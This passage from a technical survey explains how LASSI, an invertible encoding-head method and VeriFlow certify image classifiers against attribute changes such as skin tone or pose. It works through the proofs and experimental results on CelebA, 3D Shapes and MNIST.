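Suppose that a ball of radius ρ around R̂(E(x)) contains more than half of the noisy outputs, and would still do so if the code moved to any other point z′ on the segment. The smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs at z′ has its centre at R̂(z′) and a radius of at most ρ. The two balls must overlap, because otherwise their probabilities would add up to more than 1, so R̂(z′) is at most 2ρ from R̂(E(x)).

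LASSI can find a suitable ρ from the outputs at E(x) alone. Moving the code by t along the segment only shifts the noise by t. If a set has probability Φ(ε/σ) under the original noise, it has probability at least one half after any shift of up to ε. Here Φ(ε/σ) = Φ(1/0.65) ≈ 0.94, so a ball that contains about 94 percent of the outputs at E(x) contains at least half of the outputs at either end of the segment.

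LASSI estimates this radius from 10,000 noisy codes, using a share slightly above 94 percent to allow for sampling error. Finding the smallest ball exactly often takes too much computation, so Kumar and Goldstein centre the ball on the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This ball can have up to twice the smallest possible radius, which raises the bound from 2ρ to 3ρ. The raised bound is called d_cs.

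Less noise can give a looser bound. With σ = 0.5, the ball has to contain almost 98 percent of the outputs even before the allowance for sampling error, so a few extreme outputs can determine its radius. This probably explains why, for pale skin and an ordinarily trained network, the average d_cs was 42 at σ = 0.5 and 33 at σ = 0.65. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) describes how to adapt center smoothing's certificates to noise other than Gaussian.

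For the classifier C, LASSI uses ordinary randomized smoothing. It adds noise to the representation 100,000 times and computes a radius d_rs within which the smoothed classifier's label cannot change. It certifies the photograph if

d_cs < d_rs.

### Where the proof needs an exact inverse

The complete model is

M(x) = Ĉ(R̂(E(x))),

where the hats mark the smoothed versions of C and R. In Theorem 1, Peychev and colleagues assume a bijective generator and prove that if LASSI certifies x, then M(x′) = M(x) for every image x′ in D(S(x)), with a probability of at least 98.9 percent.

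Any image x′ in D(S(x)) equals D(z′) for some code z′ on the segment. The model receives only the image, so it encodes x′ and works with E(D(z′)). The proof uses bijectivity only at this step, where the identity E(D(z)) = z guarantees that the resulting code is z′ and therefore lies on the segment.

The rest of the argument takes place in latent space. The code z′ equals E(x) + t′·a for some t′ between −ε and ε, so the noisy codes around it are

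E(x) + (t′ + τ)·a.

These lie on the same line as the noisy codes around E(x), with the noise shifted by t′. Center smoothing therefore guarantees that R̂(z′) is within d_cs of R̂(E(x)), with an error probability of at most 1 percent. Since d_cs is smaller than d_rs, the smoothed classifier gives both representations the same label, with an error probability of at most 0.1 percent. The error probabilities add up to at most 1.1 percent, so both guarantees hold together with a probability of at least 98.9 percent.

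These steps don't use the other identity, D(E(x)) = x, but it ensures that D(S(x)) contains the photograph, at t = 0. Without it, the theorem would still hold but would compare the model's output for the photograph with its outputs for variations of a reconstruction.

A VAE fails when the model encodes x′. Its encoder generally does not return the code that the decoder used to produce an image, so E(D(z′)) may lie off the segment. Even a tiny deviation can invalidate the certificate, because LASSI examines R only along one line.

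Suppose codes have two coordinates, with E(x) = (0, 0) and a = (1, 0), and R returns 0 whenever the second coordinate is 0. Then all the noisy outputs are 0, and so is d_cs. But R might rise to 100 as the second coordinate increases from 0 to 0.001. If the image decoded from (0.5, 0) encodes to (0.5, 0.001), the classifier receives 100 instead of 0 and may give a different label.

A GAN would first need a separate encoder, and an approximate one causes the same problem as a VAE's.

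### What users have to deploy

The guarantee applies only to predictions made by the whole of M, including the Glow encoder and both kinds of smoothing. It does not carry over to an ordinary network that classifies pixels, even if that network agrees with M on every test photograph.

The decoder defines the certified images but is not part of M, and LASSI can certify a photograph without decoding any of them. To save training time, the released implementation computes and stores every photograph's Glow code in advance. LASSI therefore relies on Glow's design to ensure that a decoded variation encodes back to the segment, though rounding errors can make this inexact.

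The 98.9 percent is the confidence in each certificate, not the share of the segment or of the photographs that the model handles correctly. Of 312 certificates, up to 3.4 could be wrong on average. Peychev and colleagues looked for such errors by classifying the endpoints of each segment for 150 combinations of training method, task, attribute and random seed. In eight combinations, one certified photograph had a different label from an endpoint, and the other 142 had no mismatches. One error in 312 is 0.32 percent, well within the permitted 1.1 percent, but this check could not detect label changes elsewhere on the segment.

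Like any certificate for a segment of Glow codes, this one does not cover a second picture of the same face with new sensor noise, and smoothing does not extend it to such pictures. The noise added to the code runs along the same line as the segment. The noise added to the representation protects against changes of up to d_rs in the representation, but LASSI does not bound how far new sensor noise would move it.

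### Results on celebrity faces

Peychev and colleagues certified 312 test photographs from CelebA, using classifiers that detect smiles or earrings. They trained each model five times and averaged the results.

The baseline has the same structure as LASSI but trains R and C only to classify the photographs. LASSI also samples ten codes from each photograph's segment during training and penalizes R for mapping them far from the photograph's representation. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each method certified for the smile detector.

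| Attribute varied | Baseline, 64 × 64 | LASSI, 64 × 64 | Baseline, 128 × 128 | LASSI, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 0.6 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Young | 38.2 | 98.8 | 46.0 | 97.2 |
| Blond hair | 3.4 | 94.7 | 0.1 | 77.8 |
| Heavy makeup | 0.4 | 91.3 | 2.5 | 87.6 |
| Pale skin, young and blond hair | 0.0 | 86.5 | 0.0 | 72.7 |

For pale skin at 64 × 64, accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.3 to 85.9 percent. Adding the sampled codes to the training data without the penalty raised the certified share to only 12.2 percent, so the penalty accounts for most of the gain.

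The rise in the certified share from 0.6 to 98.0 percent overstates how much the model's behaviour changed. The baseline already gave both endpoints the same label as the photograph in 78.4 percent of cases, compared with 99.6 percent for LASSI. The baseline's certified share was low mainly because its representation spread out too far for the proof to work.

The tuning experiments, on 311 other photographs, show how much the spread changed. With 100,000 samples, randomized smoothing cannot certify a radius greater than about 3.8 times the noise scale, even if every sample gets the same label. The baseline's average d_cs for pale skin was 33, so certifying a radius that large required a noise scale of about 10. LASSI certified 97.1 percent of the photographs with a noise scale of 0.25, so their d_cs was below about 0.95. Some of this drop may be only a change of scale, because a network can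 shrink all its representations together. But that would also bring them closer to the classifier's decision boundary, so shrinking alone could not explain the higher certified share.

With the noise scale at 2.5, increasing the penalty's weight from 0.0025 to 0.05 raised the certified share from 15.4 to 96.1 percent and lowered accuracy only from 90.4 to 89.7 percent. R could apparently be insensitive to changes along the pale-skin direction and still keep most of the information about smiling.

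A ResNet-18 trained directly on pixels detected smiles with 90.9 percent accuracy, five points more than LASSI. A plain network trained on Glow codes, without smoothing, reached 87.2 percent. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore appears before any certification, although the two networks also differ in design.

For earrings, the certified shares need to be read alongside accuracy, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is easy to certify and would be right on 78.2 percent of the test photographs. When makeup varied, LASSI certified 98.7 percent and was right on 82.3 percent, only about four points better than the constant answer. The ResNet-18 was right on 88.2 percent.

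The choice of attribute vector strongly affects the baseline. For pale skin, the baseline's certified share was 34.0 percent with the vector perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary and 89.0 percent with the vector from the debiasing method. LASSI reached 98.8 and 98.6 percent, respectively. The perpendicular segment extended 10 units each way, close to 11.5 for the average-difference segment, so direction probably matters more here than distance. The average difference between pale and other faces may include features that a smile detector responds to.

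LASSI's representations can also work for tasks it had no labels for in training. Peychev and colleagues trained R without smile labels, then attached a smile classifier. For pale skin, the complete model was 86.2 percent accurate and LASSI certified 93.1 percent of the photographs, close to the results with smile labels.

On 128 × 128 images, LASSI's accuracy for pale skin rose to 90.0 percent, but its certified share fell to 70.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points across the five runs. Peychev and colleagues kept the settings they had tuned on smaller images, so further tuning might help. Certification took up to 6 seconds per image, which is practical for an audit but slow for a large collection of photographs.

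### A test against true rotated images

CelebA does not contain pictures of the same person with different skin tones, so Peychev and colleagues could not use it to check whether a certificate predicts the model's behaviour on real variations. They used 3D Shapes instead, a collection of computer-generated scenes that show one object in every combination of six properties, including the object's colour and the scene's orientation. Each scene therefore appears at all 15 orientations.

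The task was to identify which of ten colours the object had. To encourage the classifier to rely on orientation, Peychev and colleagues kept only training images in which five of the colours appeared at the first seven orientations and the other five at the last seven. They then computed the average code for each of these orientations in the original training set, and subtracted each of the last seven averages from each of the first seven. This gave 49 attribute vectors, and the certified set combined all of them.

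On 300 test images without this link between colour and orientation, the baseline predicted the right colour for 32.0 percent. Its prediction changed across the true orientations for 69.3 percent of the images, and it certified none. LASSI was right on every test image and certified 81.3 percent of them. Its prediction changed across the true orientations for 0.3 percent, and it certified no version of those scenes.

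The 0.3 percent is a single image out of 300, so almost any selection of certified images would have passed. The test therefore offers little evidence that LASSI can tell consistent cases from inconsistent ones. The results do show that training on segments of Glow codes can make a model consistent on true rotations. None of the roughly 244 certified images failed, which would be unlikely if more than about 1 percent of such certificates did not hold for true rotations.

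That agreement was observed in experiments, and the theorem does not guarantee it. A true rotated image has its own Glow code, which may lie outside the set that the 49 vectors span. Faces are also much harder to model than these scenes, so the agreement might not hold for skin tone or age.

### What the segment leaves out and lets in

Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that their segments may omit images that people would consider similar. Each point on a straight line of codes has only one combination of changes, so the line may leave out a picture of the same person with paler skin under slightly different light. The model could treat that picture differently without contradicting the certificate.

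They also warn that a segment may change attributes correlated with the intended one. If older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often, the average difference between young and old faces will include glasses. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) describes the same problem for vectors perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary. When the training data link two attributes, the classifier learns both, and moving a GAN's latent code across the boundary changes both in the image.

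An extra change can be harmless, since a smile detector should ignore glasses as well as age. It is a problem if it affects what the classifier should detect. If the vector for makeup also adds earrings, an earring detector should change its answer along the segment, so a certificate that its answer stays the same is evidence of a fault. Makeup and earrings are so strongly correlated in CelebA that Peychev and colleagues used five times their usual penalty for this pair. That may be one reason the pair's accuracy is low, at 82.3 percent.

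Both problems depend on what Glow has learned and on how the attribute vector represents it, so an exact inverse solves neither. Peychev and colleagues call the quality of generative models "a significant bottleneck" for their certificates, and they recommend that people inspect images decoded from the segments as part of any audit. Better flows could improve the certified sets without changing the theorem.

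Later methods address parts of LASSI's problem without a flow. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) trains classifiers with a guarantee of individual fairness, but it uses six-layer fully connected networks on records such as health claims, where similar people can be described without a generator. It compares its results with those of LCIFR, a predecessor of LASSI.

The pixel-space ellipsoids of Niazi and colleagues need no encoder, and their certificates apply to a smoothed version of an existing pixel classifier. But each ellipsoid extends in at most 500 directions, far fewer than the number of pixel values, so it too almost certainly excludes images with new sensor noise. Its directions also don't correspond to named attributes, so it can't be used to check whether the prediction would change if the person's skin were paler, which is the kind of check LASSI was built for.

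## An invertible encoder inside the classifier

LASSI's guarantee applies only to a model that contains the Glow encoder. Hanspal and Lomuscio wanted to certify ordinary image classifiers, including deep ones that a verifier could not process together with a decoder. They attached an invertible encoder to features that the classifier already computes, so the proof does not require turning a code back into pixels.

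### What can go wrong with a decoder

Hanspal and Lomuscio make three criticisms of pipelines such as ApproxLine, which feed decoded images to the classifier. Suppose the aim is to certify every real picture of a head between two poses.

The set of codes may not match those pictures. Hanspal and Lomuscio call the encoding loose if the set includes codes of other pictures, and incomplete if it leaves out the codes of some of the real pictures.

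The result also depends on the decoder. If the decoder cannot draw glasses, or if faces with and without glasses share a code, the classifier never receives the change. A proof can then wrongly suggest that glasses do not affect the classifier's answer.

The verifier has to work through every layer of the decoder as well as the classifier. For most methods, verification time can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs whose input could be either positive or negative.

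Hanspal and Lomuscio's design removes the dependence on the decoder and most of the computation. It does not prevent loose or incomplete encoding, but they measure both.

Researchers still include decoders in the systems they verify. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) verify a driving network together with a VAE's decoder. In *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) verify an encoder, a decoder and a task network as one system. They proved 44 percent of 600 robustness properties, which they consider a significant achievement for such a complex system.

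### Splitting the classifier

Hanspal and Lomuscio divide the classifier f into a feature network φ, which contains the early layers, and a task head T, which contains the rest:

f(x) = T(φ(x)).

They then add an encoding head h, an invertible network that maps the features to a code with the same number of dimensions. The complete encoder is E(x) = h(φ(x)). A decoder helps to train the latent space, usually as part of a VAE, but plays no role in the proof. For a set of codes Z, the verifier has to show that

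T(h⁻¹(z)) = c for every z in Z.

Let x′ be any image whose code E(x′) lies in Z. Undoing the encoding head recovers its features exactly, since h⁻¹(E(x′)) = φ(x′). The verified property then gives f(x′) = T(φ(x′)) = c. The certified set is therefore

{x′ : E(x′) lies in Z},

and it contains the photograph x whenever E(x) lies in Z. Earlier systems certify the images that a decoder produces from Z, whereas this one certifies the images that the encoder maps into Z.

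The feature network does not have to be invertible. In the two-pixel example, the classifier outputs "positive" if the second pixel exceeds 0.5. Let φ return only the second pixel, and let h double it. The photograph (1, 0.4) has the code 0.8. If Z runs from 0.7 to 0.9, undoing h gives features from 0.35 to 0.45, so a verifier can certify "negative". The certificate covers every image whose second pixel is in that range, whatever its first pixel is.

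The guarantee is deterministic and applies to f itself, so users can deploy the classifier without the encoding head or the decoder. But Hanspal and Lomuscio note that learning a good latent space may require training the classifier together with the head and decoder. In that case, the certificate applies to the retrained classifier, not the original.

Some codes in Z may correspond to features that no image produces. For example, if φ ends in a ReLU, no image has a negative feature, but h⁻¹ may still return one. Such codes cannot make a certificate false, but they can prevent the verifier from finding a proof.

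### Images that share features

If two images have the same features, the classifier must give them the same label. Hanspal and Lomuscio see this as an advantage over decoders. If a decoder leaves out a pair of glasses, it hides their effect on the classifier, but if φ leaves them out, they cannot affect the label.

A classifier may ignore numbers that it should use. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an invertible classifier that separates its class scores from the numbers it ignores. When they combined photograph A's scores with photograph B's ignored numbers and inverted the classifier, they got an image that looked like B but received exactly A's scores.

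Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, adjusted random noise until a network's features for it nearly matched those for a photograph. When they matched features in the last layers of image classifiers, people recognized the resulting images at close to chance, although the networks still gave them the photograph's label. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms this for single networks but finds that images matched to several convolutional networks at once can be recognizable.

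A certified set may therefore include images whose certified label is wrong. Splitting the classifier earlier reduces this problem, because fewer images have identical features at an early layer, but it also gives the verifier more layers to process.

Splitting the classifier too late can make the latent space impossible to train, because the last layers may have discarded information the decoder needs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found a similar limit in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019). They tried to detect vehicles in neighbouring lanes from the late features of a driving network developed by Audi, and the detector did little better than chance.

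### Segments, axes and regions

Hanspal and Lomuscio define three kinds of latent set. One is a segment, which joins the codes of two photographs, such as photographs of the same object in two poses. It suits any pair where the classifier should give the same answer at every point along the segment.

An axis set starts from a single photograph and varies one latent number by up to ε. Hanspal and Lomuscio use training to tie that number to a labeled attribute or a pose angle. Here the head must compute the whole code from the features, so the labels are used only in the training loss, whereas conditional VAEs often receive the label as an extra input.

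A region varies every latent number by up to ε, with the aim of covering common changes without naming them.

A VAE draws each code at random, and this step cannot be inverted, so Hanspal and Lomuscio define their sets directly on the encoder's outputs, which are the centre and spread of the distribution the code is drawn from.

To support the axis and region sets, the paper cites Wong and Kolter's guarantee that a well-trained conditional VAE can approximate real alterations from codes in a latent ball. That guarantee concerns decoded images, but this certificate requires the encoder to map a real altered photograph into Z, which the guarantee does not show.

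### Why the coupling layers have fixed scaling

One design for the encoding head uses fully connected layers, which multiply all the features by a matrix, together with invertible activation functions. The matrix has an inverse only if none of its singular values is zero. If one is close to zero, the inverse greatly magnifies rounding errors in one direction. Hanspal and Lomuscio therefore check the singular values after training.

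The other design uses affine coupling layers like Glow's, which need no such check. But standard verifiers did not support their input-dependent scaling. Hanspal and Lomuscio therefore replace the scale s(v) with a fixed learned vector s, and the shift t(v) with a single fully connected layer Wv + b. The inverse becomes

u = (u′ − Wv′ − b)/s, v = v′.

The layer and its inverse are now affine, so verifiers can process them easily. However, the layer can express no more than a fully connected one, and Hanspal and Lomuscio found it harder to train. A single-layer head was enough for good reconstructions in their experiments.

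They used VeriNet, a verifier based on linear programming. α,β-CROWN may not need the restriction, since Ladner and colleagues describe it as handling many nonlinear functions, but its bounds for a layer with varying scales could still be loose.

An affine head has a further consequence for segments. Because its inverse maps straight lines to straight lines,

h⁻¹(E(x₁) + α(E(x₂) − E(x₁))) = φ(x₁) + α(φ(x₂) − φ(x₁)).

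In that case, the verifier checks the task head on the straight line between the two photographs' features, whatever h has learned. An activation function in the head can bend this line. For axis and region sets, training always matters because h determines the directions in which the features vary.

### Certified shares and running times

Hanspal and Lomuscio needed data in which they could label or generate the changes they were studying, so they used celebrity faces from CelebA, traffic signs blended into city scenes, computer-rendered 3D objects, and the small images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

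The experiments compared the invertible encoder with decoder pipelines on segments for head flips, using classifiers that predict gender. Each pipeline received 100 queries and used the same verifier. The table gives most of the results.

| Pipeline | Image size | Certified | Counterexample found | Undecided | Seconds per certified query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 64 × 64 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
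| Deeper decoder | 64 × 64 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-18 decoder | 64 × 64 | 0 | 42 | 58 | none certified |
| Encoding head, 32 numbers | 64 × 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Encoding head, 392 numbers | 64 × 64 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Small decoder | 128 × 128 | 59 | 41 | 0 | 32.8 |
| Deeper decoder | 128 × 128 | 66 | 22 | 12 | 35.3 |
| ResNet-18 decoder | 128 × 128 | 0 | 21 | 79 | none certified |
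| Encoding head, 64 numbers | 128 × 128 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Encoding head, 392 numbers | 128 × 128 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 1.9 |

The ResNet-18 decoder produced the most realistic images by FID, a standard statistical measure, but the verifier could not certify any queries with it. This supports the criticism about the computation required, since a better decoder made the proofs harder. At 64 × 64 pixels, the verifier had to handle about 200,000 activations with this decoder, compared with 64 for the smallest encoding head.

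At 128 × 128 pixels, the certified shares were almost the same with 64-number codes as with 392-number codes, even though the shorter codes gave much poorer reconstructions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical reconstruction error was 0.23 with 64 numbers, or about 29 steps on the 256-level colour scale, and 0.04 with 392.

The new pipeline is clearly faster, but its higher certified shares are harder to interpret. With the small decoder, the verifier settled every query, and 39 of the 100 segments at 64 × 64 pixels contained a decoded image that changed the classifier's answer. With the 32-number encoding head, only one segment failed. The two pipelines test different things, so some of the 39 failures may be due to blurry reconstructions. Others may be real mistakes on intermediate poses, which the new pipeline would miss if they arise in the feature network.

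The method also worked with much deeper classifiers. For ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 networks, the verifier certified 92 to 96 of 100 segments, averaging less than 5 seconds per segment. These proofs involve at most about 1,500 activations because they skip the feature network.

For axis sets, many inputs were certifiably robust over almost the whole range of a latent number trained to follow a pose or attribute. The certified ranges for other latent numbers were much smaller, partly because changing these numbers could change the object's class. Larger latent spaces were harder to train, and their decoded images showed the intended change less reliably.

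Regions were far harder to certify. The largest certified ε was 0.01, for fewer than 10 percent of queries, in pipelines with 32-number codes. This limits the coverage of ordinary photographs, because of these sets only a region extends in every latent direction and so is sure to cover a pixel ball around x, as with Glow.

### Turning failures into pictures

When a property is false, the verifier returns a code z* for which the task head gives the wrong answer. The decoder is useful again here because it turns z* into an image, D(z*), which people need to judge the failure. Hanspal and Lomuscio call the counterexample valid if the complete classifier also fails on D(z*).

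For faces, only 34 percent of the decoded counterexamples were valid, compared with 85 percent for traffic signs and 70 percent for Fashion-MNIST. The decoder is not the exact inverse of the encoder, so the decoded image D(z*) may have different features from those that caused the failure.

A short gradient search starting at z* raised these shares to 100, 92 and 96 percent. The median search took about 3 steps for faces, 11 for signs and 10 for Fashion-MNIST. Searches that started without the verifier's counterexample took 174, 385 and 150 steps. The counterexample is therefore a good starting point even when it does not decode to a failure.

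### Does the set contain the intended change?

For segments, Hanspal and Lomuscio generated real intermediate versions of an image, such as a traffic sign at several angles between two extremes. They encoded each version and measured the distance from its code to the segment, divided by the square root of the number of latent dimensions. These distances were smaller with a trained VAE than with an untrained baseline, and smaller still when training encouraged the encoder and decoder to invert each other or when a network trained to recognize realistic codes guided the path.

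The choice of VAE made no notable difference to the verification results. An affine head would help explain this, because straight segments between features do not depend on what the head has learned.

For axis sets, the metric compares the latent number trained for the intended change with the other trained numbers. It divides the largest response among the others by the response of the correct one. A low ratio means the change mostly affects the correct number. Training with labels lowered the ratio, while ordinary VAEs gave values closer to one.

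Both metrics help in choosing a latent space, but the certificate covers an intermediate picture only if its code lies exactly in Z, not just near it. With 32 latent numbers, a code has to meet 31 independent conditions to lie on a given line, so the codes of almost all real intermediate pictures will fall off it. The certificate is sure to cover the two photographs at the ends, but may cover none of the real poses between them.

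A margin around the segment could include more of those pictures. However, the region experiments certified changes of at most 0.01 in each latent number. A margin of that size adds at most 0.01 on the distance metric's scale, while the lowest value marked on Hanspal and Lomuscio's plot of the distances is 0.3.

### Can a network help to define its own test?

Hanspal and Lomuscio raise the objection that the classifier under test supplies part of its own specification. They reply that φ and h together can be regarded as an independent encoder. On this view, the inverse head replaces a decoder followed by φ and requires less computation, so the approach is equivalent to the usual one.

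The reply is right about soundness, because the proof holds for every image whose code lies in Z, however E was obtained. But the equivalence holds only if the inverse head returns the features that φ would compute from real intermediate images, and this condition can fail exactly where φ makes a mistake.

Suppose a sign seen from the left has features (0, 0) and the same sign seen from the right has features (1, 0). The task head gives the wrong label if the second feature exceeds 1. Seen from the front, the sign has features (0.5, 5), because φ encodes that angle poorly. With an affine head, the verifier checks only the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where the label is correct, so it issues a certificate even though the classifier mislabels the front view.

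If the decoder reproduced the front view accurately, the verifier would pass that image through φ and find the error. In Hanspal and Lomuscio's design, however, the flaw that causes the wrong answer also moves the image out of the certified set. A separately trained encoder can misplace the front view too, but there is no reason to expect this where the classifier fails.

The distance metric would detect this case, since the front view's features are 5 units from the line. But computing it requires a picture of the front view, and anyone who has that picture can test the classifier on it directly. The metric is useful because it shows how often the segment misses real images, which gives some indication of how far to trust the segment elsewhere.

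Cheng and colleagues account for this kind of failure in their guarantee. They trained a small network to recognize from the driving network's late features whether the road bends to the right, and verified only the driving network's remaining layers. If the recognizer misses relevant images with probability γ, they claim the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ.

A specification based on a network's own features can include most real images if it describes a broad enough set. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) describe inputs by patterns of neuron activity instead of lines between codes. On MNIST, they could verify a large region of inputs that included 84 percent of the data.

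## VeriFlow: a flow that exact verifiers can process

Hanspal and Lomuscio avoided decoding by building their encoder on the classifier's features, but a flaw in those features can move a misclassified image out of the certified set. A separately trained flow does not depend on the classifier's features. But to certify an ordinary pixel classifier with such a flow, a verifier has to pass the latent set through the flow's decoder, and Glow's decoder contains operations that exact verifiers cannot represent. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) designed a flow without these operations.

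### Why Glow's decoder is hard to verify

Complete verifiers such as Marabou 2 describe a network with linear equations and inequalities. To describe a ReLU this way, they split it into its two affine cases and then check every combination of cases.

To decode an affine coupling layer, Glow computes

u = (u′ − t(v′))/s(v′).

If u′ and v′ both vary, this multiplies one varying quantity by another, and the scale s(v′) is the exponential of a network's output. Multiplication cannot be split into finitely many affine cases. For example, the product ab is 0 at a = b = 0 and 1 at a = b = 1, so an affine function with those values would be 0.5 at a = b = 0.5, where the product is 0.25. A similar mismatch occurs in every region, however small.

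A verifier can instead enclose the product between linear bounds. If a and b both range from 0 to 1, even the tightest linear bounds allow any value from 0 to 0.5 at a = b = 0.5, where the product is 0.25. Halving both ranges cuts the largest error to a quarter, but splitting the ranges of many quantities creates an enormous number of cases. A flow's code also has as many dimensions as the image, and errors from one layer pass through all later layers.

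### Layers that only add

VeriFlow uses additive coupling, u′ = u + m(v), where m is a ReLU network. In any region where each of m's ReLUs stays active or stays inactive, m is affine, so the layer is piecewise affine. The inverse subtracts m(v), so it is piecewise affine too. A composition of piecewise affine functions is also piecewise affine, so a verifier can treat the decoder and a ReLU classifier as one ordinary ReLU network.

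Unlike Hanspal and Lomuscio's fixed-scale coupling layers, which are affine, VeriFlow's layers can bend the latent space, because m can be a deep network.

Between coupling layers, VeriFlow mixes the channels with 1 × 1 convolutions, as Glow does. It writes each channel matrix as a product LU, where L is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal and U is upper triangular with nonzero diagonal entries. The determinant is the product of U's diagonal entries, so it is never zero and the matrix is always invertible.

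Each block applies an affine layer A, then a coupling layer, then A⁻¹. Any change of volume caused by A is reversed by A⁻¹, and additive coupling preserves volume, so the block does too. One last affine layer scales all volumes by the same factor. The density of an image x is therefore

log p(x) = log p(z) + constant, with z = E(x).

In Glow, the last term varies from image to image, so an image may have a low density even if its code has a high one. In VeriFlow, ranking images by density gives the same order as ranking their codes by density.

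### From high density to linear constraints

Abu Zaid and colleagues choose a density over codes that depends only on a norm of the code. One option is the ℓ1 norm,

‖z‖₁ = |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_d|,

and another is the ℓ∞ norm. If the density falls as the norm grows, the images above any density threshold are exactly those whose codes have a norm below some radius r.

A linear solver can represent these regions exactly. For the ℓ∞ norm, the constraints are −r ≤ zᵢ ≤ r for every i. For the ℓ1 norm, it is enough to add a variable aᵢ for each latent number and require

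−aᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ aᵢ and a₁ + … + a_d ≤ r.

The standard normal density used in Glow would give ℓ2 balls, whose definition involves squares.

Users can choose the radius so that a random code falls inside the region with a given probability q. If the flow has learned the data well, the region contains a fraction q of real images. LASSI and ApproxLine certify variations of particular photographs, while VeriFlow is meant to certify a property of all inputs above a density threshold, including ones nobody has photographed.

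### Testing whether the certificate covers a photograph

Suppose that a verifier proves a property for every image decoded from a code of norm at most r. The certificate covers a photograph x exactly when

‖E(x)‖ ≤ r.

If the norm of E(x) is at most r, then x = D(E(x)) is one of the decoded images. Conversely, if x = D(z) for a certified code z, then E(x) = E(D(z)) = z, so the norm of E(x) is at most r. The test takes one pass through the encoder. Because the flow satisfies both inverse identities, the test gives no false positives or false negatives, whereas with a VAE it could give either.

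The one-layer flow on two pixels from the discussion of Glow uses only additive coupling, so the test applies to it directly. The photograph (1, 0.4) has the code (1, −0.6), whose ℓ1 norm is 1.6. If each latent number has the Laplace density ½e^(−|z|), the probability that a random code has a norm of at most r is

1 − (1 + r)e^(−r).

This is 0.475 at r = 1.6, so the photograph lies on the edge of the 47.5 percent region and inside every larger one. The 90 percent region extends to r ≈ 3.89, so any property certified for that region applies to the photograph.

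"The classifier labels the image negative" cannot be such a property, because the code (0, 0.6), whose norm is only 0.6, decodes to the image (0, 0.6), which the classifier labels "positive". The label is constant only up to r = 0.5, and the region within that radius holds 9 percent of the probability and excludes the photograph. A region that covers most inputs will usually contain more than one class, so the property must be one that should hold for every class in the region, or the flow must model a single class.

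A verifier can still use this kind of flow to certify one label near one photograph. The earlier box around the code, in which each latent number varies by up to 0.04, is also a set of linear constraints. No code in the box has a norm above 1.68, so the whole box lies in the 90 percent region and all its variations are fairly likely under the model. Certifying the box would show that the label holds near the photograph. However, the published VeriFlow experiments do not centre regions on the codes of particular photographs.

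### One proof for many zeros

The main experiment concerns what Abu Zaid and colleagues call global robustness. For every image D(z) in the high-density region, the classifier must give the same label to D(z) and to every image within pixel distance ε of it. On their conference poster, Abu Zaid and colleagues explain that one such proof for a q percent region implies ordinary pixel-ball robustness for q percent of the dataset. (The paper's text gives this share as 1 − q, which does not match its own definition.)

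A classifier can satisfy the property only if it gives the whole region a single label. The region of codes is connected and the decoder is continuous, so the decoded images also form a connected set. If the label never changes within ε of any image in this set, it cannot change along any path through the set. A flow trained on all ten digits therefore could not provide a useful global certificate of this kind, because a good classifier must give different digits different labels.

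The experiment avoided this by training the flow only on handwritten zeros from MNIST, at 28 × 28 pixels. The flow had one coupling block, and the classifier was a two-layer ReLU network with 91 percent accuracy. With ε = 0.001, Marabou 2 completed the global proof in 3.7 seconds. Proving robustness separately for each image took longer in total after about 170 images with Marabou 2, or 160 with α,β-CROWN. With ε = 0.1, where the classifier was not robust, the global search for a counterexample was faster than checking images separately after about 23 images with Marabou 2, or 7 with α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN could not run the global task because it did not support that type of specification.

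These figures do not show that one proof can cover most zeros. Marabou 2 behaved erratically when the task combined several networks, so Abu Zaid and colleagues replaced the high-density region with a small box containing less than 1 percent of it. If this means 1 percent of the probability, fewer than about 10 of the roughly 1,000 zeros in the test set would fall inside the box. Checking 10 images separately would take about 0.2 seconds, so a single proof would save time only if it covered a far larger region.

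VeriFlow makes exact verification possible in principle, but earlier tests on digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels show that it quickly becomes difficult as regions grow. The flows had three additive coupling layers, and the classifiers had between 1 and 15 layers. Marabou 2, an exact verifier, and ERAN, an incomplete one that encloses outputs in zonotopes, both proved within seconds that a classifier labels every image from part of the top 1 percent region as "0". Their running times grew only linearly with the classifier's depth. But when the region grew, Marabou 2 reached its limit of 200 seconds on a task that ERAN finished in 20 milliseconds.

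The same tests also produced more informative counterexamples. The property required the classifier to be highly confident whenever it labeled an image "7" or "8". The verifier found violations that looked like noise when it searched all possible images, but recognizable digits when it searched only the top 1 percent region. A search of an outer band of the distribution, excluding the most extreme 1 percent, found unusual digits that the classifier labeled with too much confidence.

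### How well the flows fit the data

The radius of a region is meaningful only if the norms of real images' codes follow the model's distribution. Abu Zaid and colleagues compared the two distributions for images of the digit zero and found that the share of codes below any given norm differed by at most 0.0375. A region meant to hold 90 percent of zeros would therefore hold between about 86 and 94 percent of the zeros they tested. The other digits gave similar results, though not all met the acceptance criterion.

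The user can easily correct a poor fit in the norms by encoding held-out photographs and choosing the radius that contains 90 percent of their codes. A certificate for that radius covers that 90 percent of the photographs even if the learned density is wrong, because the membership test does not depend on the density.

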